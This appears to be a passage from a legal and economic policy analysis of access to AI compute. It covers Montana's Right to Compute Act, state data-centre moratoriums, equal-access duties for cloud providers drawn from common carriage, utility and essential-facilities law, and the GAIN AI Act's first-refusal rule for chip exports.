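The test closely follows strict scrutiny, which American courts apply to laws that, for example, treat people differently by race or censor speech for its content. Land-use rules normally face a test that is much easier for the government to meet. Since the Supreme Court decided *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926), courts have generally upheld zoning unless it is arbitrary and unrelated to public health, safety or welfare. Montana's act therefore gives data centres more protection from land-use rules than factories or houses have.

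Suppose a Montana county bans data centres above 20 megawatts because the cooling fans at an existing one keep the neighbours awake. A company that wants to expand its own data centre sues. The county has to show that it is pursuing a compelling interest, which the act defines as one "of the highest order" that no less restrictive measure could achieve. The act names four interests that count:

- making AI-controlled critical infrastructure adopt a risk management policy
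- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances that data centres create

Noise that keeps neighbours awake is a classic nuisance, so the county meets this part of the test. It must then show that the ban is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. It would probably lose on this point, because a decibel limit at the property line would let the neighbours sleep and the company expand. Had the county passed that limit instead, the rule would probably have survived.

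A rule can survive a strict test. The law professor Adam Winkler found in 2006 that federal courts had upheld about 30% of the laws they examined under strict scrutiny. The list of interests in Montana's act is also open-ended, so a county can argue that a purpose not on the list is just as important.

The act has no section on lawsuits, damages or penalties. A company would have to use Montana's general procedures for challenging government decisions, or raise the act as a defence if a county took the company to court.

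### What the act leaves out

In Hohfeld's terms, Montana's act creates an immunity but no claim, so it does not require anyone to sell, rent or give out compute. It also would not make a privately owned electricity company connect a new data centre to the grid, because such a company is not a government entity.

Under its own terms, the act does not override federal law. Export rules on chips apply in Montana as elsewhere. So would the federal moratorium on AI data centres proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, if Congress passed it. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) describes the moratorium as one of the most severe proposals in the country.

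### Attempts to copy it

In August 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of more than 2,000 state legislators that also accepts support from businesses, adopted the *Right to Compute Act* as a model bill for other states. It reproduces most of Montana's text but omits the duty on those who run critical infrastructure with AI.

New Hampshire considered a constitutional amendment and a bill. The amendment, CACR 6, would have provided that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2026). A House committee backed the bill, HB 1124, 15–0, and the full House passed it on 11 March, but the Senate sent it to "interim study" on 14 May, according to the docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right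 to compute* (2026). It did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026).

Montana was the only state with a right-to-compute law in force when supporters of the idea surveyed the states in spring 2026, and no other state appears to have enacted one since. Ohio's HB 392 (Ohio Legislature, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*) and South Carolina's bill (South Carolina General Assembly, *Right to Compute Act*, 2025) were still in House committees in March 2026. An Idaho bill had already failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

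South Dakota shows how much the politics had changed. Gizmodo listed it among the states considering a right to compute, but in 2026 its legislature passed the *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens* (2026), which protects residents from higher utility costs and clarifies the authority to regulate data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

### The supporters' argument

The argument assumes that computing is already an exercise of constitutional rights. Taylor Barkley's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025) describes the computer as an amplifier of human thought, like the abacus. Barkley, of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter technology regulation, says the act affirms an existing right, much as the First Amendment protected online speech before anyone had imagined the internet.

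In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted part of this argument when it held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But owning ten thousand chips looks more like owning a factory than like publishing code, and governments can regulate factories for ordinary reasons. Even if the premise is true, it does not justify a strict test for every restriction on compute, because courts do not usually apply one to restrictions on property.

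Supporters say that restrictions favour the companies already at the top. In *State AI Policy Toolkit*, published by ALEC, Morabito (2026) argues that broad rules make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Barkley and Chinault warn in *Right to Compute Explained* that limits on computing could leave people dependent on centralised cloud providers. They also warn that licences tied to compute thresholds could require universities and startups to get government approval before training advanced models.

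Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the startup that wants 1,000 H100s for a year would pay $24 million in rent. A licence that costs $1 million in legal fees and paperwork would add about 4% to that, but less than 0.1% to the rent for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. A threshold can reverse this effect by exempting small companies. Barkley and Chinault use the example of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. They acknowledge that its thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but object that it would have set a precedent for lower thresholds later. The premise is therefore a stronger argument against rules that apply to everyone than against safety thresholds for frontier models, though an act like Montana's could block both.

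Supporters conclude that government should carry the burden of proof. In Barkley and Chinault's version, people are presumed free to compute lawfully, and regulators should punish harmful conduct without restricting the tools. This gives builders some certainty, because a council cannot close a site on a vague suspicion. But going to court costs money. A county with one part-time lawyer may drop a defensible noise rule when a hyperscaler threatens to sue, and a startup with a good case may be unable to afford a lawsuit.

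### Objections to the form of the right

Montana's act applies on its face to "any law", including the legislature's own, but an ordinary statute cannot bind later legislatures. To cap the size of training runs, Montana's lawmakers could repeal the act, exempt the cap from it, or state in the new law that the cap is narrowly tailored. A court might still read an ambiguous later law in light of the act, and lawyers could cite the act's opening finding. But judges decide what the constitution means, and a legislative finding cannot change that meaning. New Hampshire's amendment would have bound the legislature, which may help explain why the House killed it while passing the statute.

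The word "lawful" is also ambiguous. If the act protects only lawful uses of compute, the legislature can remove the protection by making a use unlawful. Supporters can reply that "lawful purposes" refers to a person's aim. Under that reading, predicting the weather is a lawful purpose whatever the size of the training run, and committing fraud is not. A court would probably prefer this reading, since the first leaves the act with almost no effect on statutes.

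Neither problem does much to protect towns and agencies, which cannot repeal a state law. Ohio's bill makes this more explicit than Montana's, because it names only state agencies and political subdivisions. Montana placed its right in the state code under "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property" (Montana Legislature, *Right to compute*, 2025). In practice, these measures may therefore move decisions about data centres from town councils to the state capital and the courts.

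Some supporters want that result. The Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* invites readers to imagine developers building without needing permission. Gizmodo finds the same connection suspicious because the bills appeared just as large companies were racing to build data centres.

### Whether the right would let more be built

If local and state rules hold back construction, a right that removes them could increase the supply of compute. The number of such rules grew in 2026. Bernard, who tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, counted 473 in the 2026 legislatures. Almost 90% addressed or investigated problems that data centres cause, and only 11% offered new or larger incentives to build. Legislatures had enacted 47 of the bills by the end of July, of which 16 imposed new regulations and nine reduced existing incentives.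 In September, California's governor signed seven more data-centre laws, mainly on environmental and consumer effects (Ortiz, 2026, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*).

Most of this regulates data centres without stopping them. Bernard doubts that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much, given how badly the leading AI companies want compute. Outright bans have come mostly from local governments. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that state bills were struggling to pass while towns and councils were managing to block projects. The limits on local government are therefore the part of Montana's act most likely to affect supply. Local resistance also helps explain why the idea has lost support. Florida's 2026 law, for example, lets local governments keep their power over where data centres go (Kiowa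 County Press, *Florida has new law regulating AI data centers*).

New York went furthest. Its legislature passed a data center moratorium in June 2026, two months after Maine's governor vetoed one in that state. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had earlier wanted to leave the matter to municipalities, then ordered her own moratorium. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* describes the bill's terms, and Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes the order's.

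| | Legislature's bill | Governor's Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centre | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more |
| What stops | State environmental permits | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| Duration | One year | Until the state finishes an impact study, probably about a year |
| Main exemptions | Projects already under construction | Manufacturing, medical care, education and research |
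| Status | Passed in June 2026; no signature or veto found by early December | In effect since 14 July 2026 |

Hughes (2026) reports in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that the bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on 2 September, and that she often leaves contentious bills until late in the year. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reports that the order alone halted $10 billion of development.

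### Whether the nuisance exception would save a moratorium

Montana's act has no force in New York, but if Montana adopted Hochul's order, the state would probably rely first on the act's exception for common-law nuisances. A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use of their land, and a public nuisance interferes with a right the community shares, such as the use of a river.

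Hochul justified the pause by citing higher utility bills, depleted water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Noise fits the exception well, and draining a neighbour's water supply may fit too. A higher electricity bill is a real loss, but it does not interfere with the customer's land. The order also cites grid reliability and the risk that customers will pay for power lines that data centres later abandon (isoclivecivic, 2026, *New York State E.O. 62*). The state would have to defend those as compelling interests outside the list.

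The government would then have to show that the pause is narrow enough, which is harder. Nuisance depends on location, but a statewide pause treats a site beside a school the same as one in an old steelworks. The exemptions also weaken the government's case, because a 60-megawatt research centre strains the grid as much as a 60-megawatt commercial one. New York's bill itself contains a less restrictive alternative. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that the bill would create new utility rate classes. These could make large data centres pay their own costs without stopping any of them. The government would also struggle to prove that a pause is "demonstrably necessary" if it is pausing construction to find out how much harm data centres do.

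The nuisance exception would therefore probably allow a noise limit but not a pause like New York's. Montana could also defend a pause under its constitution, which guarantees a clean and healthful environment in the same section that protects property. The state's Supreme Court enforced that guarantee in a climate case, *Held v. State*, in 2024. A pause based on it might survive, since no statute can override the constitution.

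### Who would own the added compute

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. A cluster of 1,000 would draw 1.4 megawatts, so New York's rules would not stop the startup from building one. The 32,000 H100s needed to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three months would draw about 45 megawatts, which is just under the threshold in Hochul's order but well over the one in the bill. These moratoriums mostly affect companies that build very large sites, and those companies would also be the first to benefit from a right to compute.

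Smaller trainers could still gain if new sites brought rents down. Suppose the right allowed one more 100-megawatt data centre with 48,000 GB300 chips, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. If ownership matched the global pattern, hyperscalers would own about 34,000 of the chips. The site would add 0.2% to the 52 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026. If rents fell by the same percentage, the startup would save about $55,000 on a $24 million rental.

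A larger effect would take far more construction. In May 2026, New York had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre power, enough for about 5.8 million GB300s. If companies built all of it, and would not otherwise have built any of it elsewhere, the world's compute would rise by more than a quarter. Rents might then fall by about a fifth, which would save the startup roughly $5 million. The true effect would be much smaller, because developers often request power in several places for a single project, and a company that cannot build in New York can build in Texas. When chips or memory are the bottleneck, as memory was for some operators in early 2026, an extra site changes only where the chips are installed.

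On these numbers, a state right to compute would do little to increase the number of frontier trainers. It might help existing ones grow, and frontier users could benefit if some of the new capacity served them. Smaller trainers would gain slightly lower rents and some protection against future state limits on the machines they own. The right would matter a great deal to the hypothetical family Barkley and Chinault describe, which needs special approval to run a powerful home server.

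The right could also hinder other laws meant to widen access. If Montana required cloud companies to rent to every customer on equal terms, a company could argue that the state was restricting how it used its own chips. The state would then have to show that equal access was a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. A requirement from Congress would not face this challenge, because Montana's act does not limit federal law.

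## A duty on sellers to serve customers on equal terms

Congress has never required cloud companies to rent compute to every customer on equal terms. To do so, it could draw on three older bodies of law. Common carriage requires a business to serve everyone who asks, without unjust discrimination. Public utility regulation adds control over prices and usually a duty to build enough capacity. The essential facilities doctrine, part of competition law, occasionally forces a dominant company to share something its rivals cannot compete without.

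| Legal route | Who owes the duty | Who sets the price | Duty to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common carriage | A business that offers to serve the public, or that a statute names | The seller, within limits: reasonable rates, alike for like customers | Usually none |
| Public utility regulation | A company under a regulator, traditionally a local monopoly | The regulator | Usually yes |
| Essential facilities | A dominant company that controls something rivals need | The companies, or failing that a court or competition authority | Rarely |

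### Common carriage

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) traces common carriage back to the Roman Empire. In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 applied it to railways, and the Communications Act of 1934 extended similar rules to telephone companies. The 1887 act allowed different prices for different services but forbade charging one customer more than another for the same kind of service under substantially similar circumstances.

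If no statute settles whether a business is a common carrier, American courts look at how it treats the public. In *NARUC v. FCC* (1976), a federal appeals court held that a common carrier serves people without distinction, while a private carrier decides case by case whether to deal and on what terms. Cloud companies do both, since they post prices for on-demand chips but negotiate large contracts individually. A court could therefore treat the same company as a common carrier for its on-demand chips and a private supplier for the large clusters that matter for frontier training. Congress could avoid this problem by making cloud companies common carriers by statute, as it did with oil pipelines in 1906.

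### Public utility regulation

In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) want state utility commissions, which already regulate electricity, to enforce open pricing, equal treatment and technical compatibility between clouds. They describe utilities as essentially legal monopolies under government oversight. They compare cloud companies to nineteenth-century railways, which gave Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid full price.

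Courts have resisted attempts to treat search engines and social media as common carriers, partly because those services tailor what each user sees. Nie and colleagues argue that compute is different because a provider can meter it and sell the same product to everyone. That describes an on-demand GPU-hour well, but is much less true of a cluster that a laboratory helped to design.

Setting a price would be harder for compute than for electricity. Regulators usually add up a company's running costs, the yearly loss in value of its equipment and a permitted return on investment, then divide by the amount sold. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server, network and building, costs $40,000, running it costs $2,000 a year, and the permitted return averages another $2,000 a year. If customers rent the chip 90% of the time and it stays useful for five years, the regulated price is $1.52 an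 hour. If it stays useful for only three years, the price is $2.20. Misjudging the chip's useful life by two years therefore changes the price by about 45%, while the same mistake hardly matters for a power station, which lasts for decades.

Both prices are below the $2.74 that customers paid in October 2026. At either one, customers would probably ask for more chips than the company had, and the commission would have to decide which customers got them. A traditional utility would have to build more capacity to meet the demand. In return, it usually gets a territory without competitors, which no cloud company has. State commissions would also have trouble deciding who is in charge when a startup in California rents chips in Texas from a company in Washington.

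### The essential facilities doctrine

Under this doctrine, a company can owe access to its rivals even if no statute mentions its industry. The standard American test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI, a new long-distance telephone company, needed to connect to AT&T's local networks, and AT&T refused. A federal appeals court required MCI to show four things:

- a monopolist controls the essential facility
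- a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it
- the monopolist denies the competitor the use of it
- the monopolist could feasibly provide it

Suppose Google refuses to rent 1,000 chips to a startup that trains rival models. The startup could easily prove the refusal, but it would have trouble proving that Google has a monopoly. In the last quarter of 2024, Amazon had 31% of the worldwide cloud market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, according to Synergy Research Group figures that Ramzanali cites. Courts rarely find monopoly power at such shares, and the doctrine does not normally combine competitors' shares. The law firm Steptoe, in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*, likewise says that no single company is a monopoly supplier in the British market. Google could also reply that other companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, have duplicated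 the facility. If its chips were all in use, it could add that serving the startup was not feasible.

The Supreme Court made such claims even harder in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). It said it had never recognised the doctrine and declined to adopt or reject it. It warned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, and requires judges to act as planners who set prices and terms. The Court also saw no need for the doctrine where a regulator can already order access, so a cloud neutrality statute would probably displace these claims.

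European law started from a similarly strict position. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that refusing access is unlawful only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher would have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a newspaper as large as its rival, not just that it was too small to afford one itself. A startup that cannot afford a data centre would fail this test, because several larger companies run data centres profitably.

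The court loosened the test in February 2025. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for car screens, work with an app for finding car-charging stations. The court held that if a dominant company developed a digital platform intending to let others use it, refusing access can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable to the app. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it may have to do the necessary work within a reasonable time, for reasonable payment.

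The *Android Auto* ruling could help the startup, because hyperscalers built their clouds for other companies to use. Meta built its data centres for itself, so the stricter *Bronner* test would probably still protect it. But the startup would first have to prove that the seller is dominant, which European authorities rarely find below a market share of about 40%. The ruling also concerned software. Once Google has written the code to connect one charging app, it can connect a second without affecting the first, whereas a chip can train only one company's model at a time. A full data centre would probably count as an objective justification for refusing.

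### Proposals for the cloud

Such obstacles are one reason Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, prefer rules that apply in advance. They argue that antitrust cases take years and fix one practice at a time, and that American courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines over four decades. They also doubt that open models will solve the problem, because whoever runs those models still needs chips and cloud services.

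In a shorter version, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania propose requiring cloud companies to serve all customers at uniform public prices. They think price rules are necessary because a seller could otherwise evade a duty to serve by quoting a price nobody can pay. They consider structural separation, which would bar a cloud company from competing with its customers, easier to enforce. A regulator can check what a company owns more easily than whether it treats thousands of customers fairly.

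Ramzanali turns these ideas into a draft federal bill. Within twelve months, cloud companies would have to give up any business that develops, sells or uses AI models, though they could keep models that improve their own operations. They would also have to verify the identity of certain foreign customers and let customers move their data elsewhere for free. The neutrality section would ban discrimination among "similarly situated users" in access, price and quality. It would also forbid volume discounts, free credits and exit fees, and would stop cloud companies from favouring affiliated companies when supply is short.

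The bill would force Google to give up either its cloud business or Google DeepMind. Meta could carry on as before, because the bill exempts companies that use only their own computers. SpaceX, which trains Grok and rents chips to Anthropic, would have to stop doing one or the other. If it kept Grok, the bill would remove one of the largest sellers from the market.

SpaceX might avoid the choice because of how the bill defines cloud computing. The definition comes from the US standards agency NIST and describes on-demand access to a "shared pool" of resources. A customer that leases a whole data centre for years may not be sharing a pool with anyone. If courts read the definition that way, the neutrality rules would cover small rentals but not the contracts that take most of the new supply.

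The effect of the duty also depends heavily on which customers count as similarly situated. OpenAI and a startup with eighteen months of funding differ in credit, contract length and cluster size. If all those differences count, almost no two customers are similarly situated and the rule forbids very little. If none count, the seller has to bear the risk that the startup fails halfway through its contract. The ban on volume discounts partly settles this question for prices, but the bill leaves it to regulators and courts for access.

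Opponents see less need for new rules. American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* argues that large cloud companies reduce their customers' costs and that regulators should use existing antitrust law against specific bad practices. That approach avoids breaking up businesses that work well, but it would do little for a startup that cannot prove a monopoly.

### Equal access to models

A right to compute would not include access to finished models, which would need a separate rule. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool used Claude by default, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help OpenAI, their main competitor, but Anthropic also sold its own coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) use the case in *AI Neutrality* to argue for a rule that would stop model developers from discriminating unreasonably in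 price, speed or quality among similarly situated customers, including the developers' own products.

A neutrality rule for models would protect users of frontier models, especially businesses that build on someone else's model. It would not help a startup that wants to train its own.

A rule covering models raises its own safety questions, because developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse a customer. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that developers may refuse terrorists and criminals. Harder cases would include a customer that the developer suspects of using its model's answers to train a rival model, or a staged release like that of GPT-6 Astra.

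### Evidence that sellers favour some buyers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using its power to compel companies to hand over internal documents. Its *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that some partners received much larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, which it linked to "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but could not commit to long deals.

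These documents show that large customers got better terms. They are weaker evidence that the terms were unfair, because large customers in most industries pay less, and FTC staff did not compare the partners' discounts with those that other big customers had negotiated. Ramzanali cites the report as finding that one hyperscaler put a startup behind a large AI partner in the queue for chips, but the staff write only that the partnerships' needs may at times have made it difficult for cloud companies to have compute left for others. Their documents end in September 2024, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. After the change of administration, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance was uncertain.

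Some discounts are open to everyone but still favour large customers. According to the FTC, Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU rentals to customers who committed for three years. At the median advertised H100 price of October 2026, that discount would cut the yearly rent for 1,000 chips from $31 million to under $14 million. A startup with eighteen months of funding cannot responsibly sign for three years, so it would pay more than twice as much for the same chips.

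Exit fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, are probably a smaller obstacle to training. At Amazon's usual list prices of 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte, moving 15 trillion tokens of text (about 60 terabytes) costs around $5,000, and moving a petabyte of video costs a little over $50,000. Both are small beside a rent of $24 million a year. Rewriting software for a different supplier's chips and systems can cost far more than these fees. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

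### Rivals that rent to one another

In 2025 and 2026, cloud companies agreed to supply compute to competing AI developers, which would be hard to explain if they wanted to deny them compute. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. The next month Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, announced a $38 billion contract to supply OpenAI over seven years. Later that month Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. In 2026 Anthropic also rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX.

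Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing capacity also ended after the FTC staff had finished collecting documents. In January 2025 the companies replaced it with a right for Microsoft to match other offers of new capacity, which Microsoft gave up that October.

These deals are good evidence that sellers will supply a direct competitor that can pay. But all the buyers were committing billions of dollars, so we can infer little from the deals about how sellers treat startups. A supplier also learns about its customers. According to the FTC, one cloud company described its partnership as a crystal ball for AI's future infrastructure needs in internal documents.

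A startup that cannot get chips has therefore more likely lost out to a customer with a longer contract than to its supplier's own AI laboratory. A rule against favouring affiliates would not stop suppliers from preferring customers with longer contracts.

### The UK and EU investigations

European regulators have looked mainly at how easily customers can leave a cloud company, rather than at which customers it serves. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a formal investigation in October 2023. Its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended in July 2025 considering whether Microsoft and Amazon have "strategic market status" in cloud services, a status that would let the CMA impose tailored rules on them.

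The CMA's board decided against this in March 2026, at least for now. It accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on exit fees and on making their services work with other clouds, as Tech Policy Press reports in *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. It chose instead to open a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software. The law firm Steptoe sees the outcome as typical of the CMA's recent preference for negotiated solutions. Macfarlanes, another law firm, calls it a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* and expects people to ask whether the CMA is underusing its new powers.

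The EU's Data Act goes further on exit fees and is due to ban charges for switching cloud providers from 12 January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. It aimed to finish them in about a year.

Designating a cloud provider as a gatekeeper would not by itself give customers a right to be served. The Digital Markets Act's requirement of fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to clouds. The Commission has opened a third investigation into whether the act's rules suit cloud computing, which could lead to new duties. For now, neither the UK nor the EU cases would give a startup a claim to chips that a seller has promised to someone else.

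### What oil pipelines do when they are full

A common carrier has to serve customers only up to its capacity. A railway with no empty wagons can legally leave grain behind, as long as it chooses fairly whose grain to leave. An equal-terms rule for compute would therefore need a method for choosing whom to serve when capacity runs short. American oil pipelines have one, because they are common carriers and often receive more requests than they can meet.

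Oil companies tell the pipeline operator each month how much they want to ship. If the total exceeds capacity, the operator rations space by a published method. Some operators cut every request by the same percentage. Others give most of the space to established shippers in proportion to their past shipments and reserve a small part for newcomers.

Pipelines also sign long contracts, since lenders want committed customers before they finance construction. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) generally allows this if the pipeline first offers the contracts publicly, in an "open season", and keeps at least 10% of capacity for shippers without contracts. Customers who want protection from rationing usually have to pay more than shippers without contracts. In the compute market, by contrast, a long contract often brings both guaranteed chips and a discount.

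Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, long contracts take 90,000, and forty startups each request 1,000 of the remaining 10,000 for a year. Cutting every request equally gives each startup 250 chips. A barrel of oil is just as useful in a smaller shipment, but a startup with a quarter of the chips takes four times as long to train the same model. The data centre could instead give each startup all 1,000 chips for three months, in turn. Each startup would get about 2.2 million GPU-hours under either method, enough for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but its training run would take three months instead of a year. A lottery could also give ten startups all 1,000 chips for the full year and the other thirty nothing.

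Proportional cuts also reward customers who exaggerate their needs. If one startup asks for 10,000 chips while the other thirty-nine each ask honestly for 1,000, it receives about 2,040 and they receive about 204 each. Deposits and penalties for leaving chips idle would discourage exaggerating, although large deposits would again favour rich customers. Rationing by past use would be worse for newcomers, because OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest records.

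Ramzanali's bill would require cloud companies to publish how they prioritise customers and would forbid them from favouring affiliates. It would not reserve capacity or prescribe how to divide it, so a company could obey the bill and still give every chip to the customers who sign the longest contracts.

A reserve on the pipeline model would help smaller trainers most. In a new 100-megawatt data centre with 48,000 GB300s, a 10% reserve would be 4,800 chips, or about 12,000 H100-equivalents. That could supply twelve startups with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s each. A company that got the whole reserve would need about eight months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and more than six years for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

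### Whether a long contract is discrimination

American transport law generally accepts long contracts if they are open to everyone who can meet the terms. In *Sea-Land v. ICC* (1984), a federal appeals court held that carriers could charge special contract rates and still treat customers equally if they offered those rates to anyone willing and able to accept the same conditions. FERC takes a similar view of pipelines.

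By that standard, a cloud company could require a five-year commitment and a quarter of the price in advance, as long as it made the offer public and accepted any startup that raised the money. A private deal that nobody else had the chance to match would be more vulnerable to challenge, and many of the largest compute contracts begin as private negotiations. Ramzanali's bill is stricter about price because it bans discounts for committed spending, but it still allows the commitments, so OpenAI could reserve the whole site as long as it paid the same hourly rate as everyone else.

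Congress could apply an equal-terms rule to contracts that companies have already signed. After a train accident, the Louisville & Nashville Railroad promised a couple named Mottley free travel for life as a settlement. Congress banned most free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the railroad could no longer honour its promise. Cancelling a laboratory's reserved cluster would be a far larger interference, and the laboratory would probably demand compensation.

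Waiting for the contracts to expire avoids that dispute but gives newcomers old hardware. If a seller's five-year contracts end at evenly spaced dates, about a fifth of its committed chips come free each year, and those chips are already five years old. Anthropic has reportedly decided to give up some 50,000 H200s, an example of a leading developer letting its older chips go first. An equal-terms rule would do more for newcomers trying to train frontier models if it applied when a seller first offers a new site, before anyone has reserved it.

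## Priority for domestic buyers

Under an equal-terms rule, sellers can still choose among customers who offer the same terms. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act) would have limited that choice by letting American buyers claim advanced AI chips before the maker exported them to China and some other countries. The Senate passed a version in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. It is the closest Congress has come to creating a right to buy AI chips.

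### How first refusal would have worked

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, first proposed the measure on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). On 6 November, they and four colleagues introduced a longer version as a separate bill (U.S. Senate, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

Under the November bill, a chipmaker would need a licence from the Commerce Department to export data-centre chips to a "country of concern", or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. Before applying, the chipmaker would have to:

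1. publish a notice inviting American buyers to ask about the chips
2. wait at least 15 business days for requests, which could be for all the chips or for fewer
3. give preference to any American buyer who took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days
4. certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, could not reasonably foresee the export causing one within 12 months, and was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms

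The department would have to refuse any application without these certificates. The two waiting periods could add up to six weeks.

The backlog certificate is stricter than first refusal. A single documented order from an American buyer counts as a backlog if the chipmaker cannot fill it within a standard delivery time. A chipmaker that could not deliver 1,000 chips to a startup in that time could not export 50,000 comparable ones. But the bill does not specify how long a standard delivery time is. According to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, customers in late 2024 had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. If 12 months was standard, those orders would not have counted as a backlog.

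The bill identifies chips partly by "total processing performance", the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, well above the highest threshold of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for China, to score just under 2,400, which keeps it below all the performance thresholds. But the bill also covers data-centre chips that can read 1,400 gigabytes or more from memory each second, so it covers the H20, which reads about 4,000.

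The bill would give American buyers less than the word "right" suggests. The chipmaker would have to submit its certificates to the Commerce Department, but the bill does not let buyers sue if they don't get chips. A chipmaker that stopped selling to countries of concern would owe American buyers nothing. The bill also covers sales, not rentals, so the startup that rents 1,000 H100s would benefit only if its cloud company bought more chips.

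### Whether sales to allies were covered

Accounts of the GAIN AI Act differ on which foreign sales American buyers would have priority over. The law firm Akin, in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and the trade publication MeriTalk describe priority over any sale abroad. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* limits the priority to sales to adversaries such as China and Russia and to countries that host their bases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supported the bill, used both descriptions. Its September announcement, MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, refers to sales "abroad", while its October announcement refers to "countries of concern".

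None of the three published texts gives Americans first refusal over sales to close allies. The confusion probably comes from the September amendment, which contains two separate rules. One requires a licence for exports to all but three groups of mostly friendly countries. The other gives Americans first refusal only over sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to countries that US intelligence believes host, or intend to host, an embargoed country's bases. Neither rule would have applied to a sale to Canada. A sale to Saudi Arabia would have needed a licence but would not have been subject to first refusal unless the provision on bases applied. That provision could have covered a friendly country such as Djibouti, which hosts both an American base and a Chinese one.

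The November bill and its companion, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), drop the rule on bases and use a fixed list of countries.

| | Senate amendment, September 2025 | House bill, October 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales subject to first refusal | To embargoed countries and hosts of their bases | To about two dozen listed countries, and to their companies anywhere | Same as the House bill |
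| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Terms for the American buyer | Those in the notice | Those on which the chips are offered | Not specified, but foreigners may not get better ones |
| Price in the public notice | Required | Left to regulators | Chipmaker may keep it secret |

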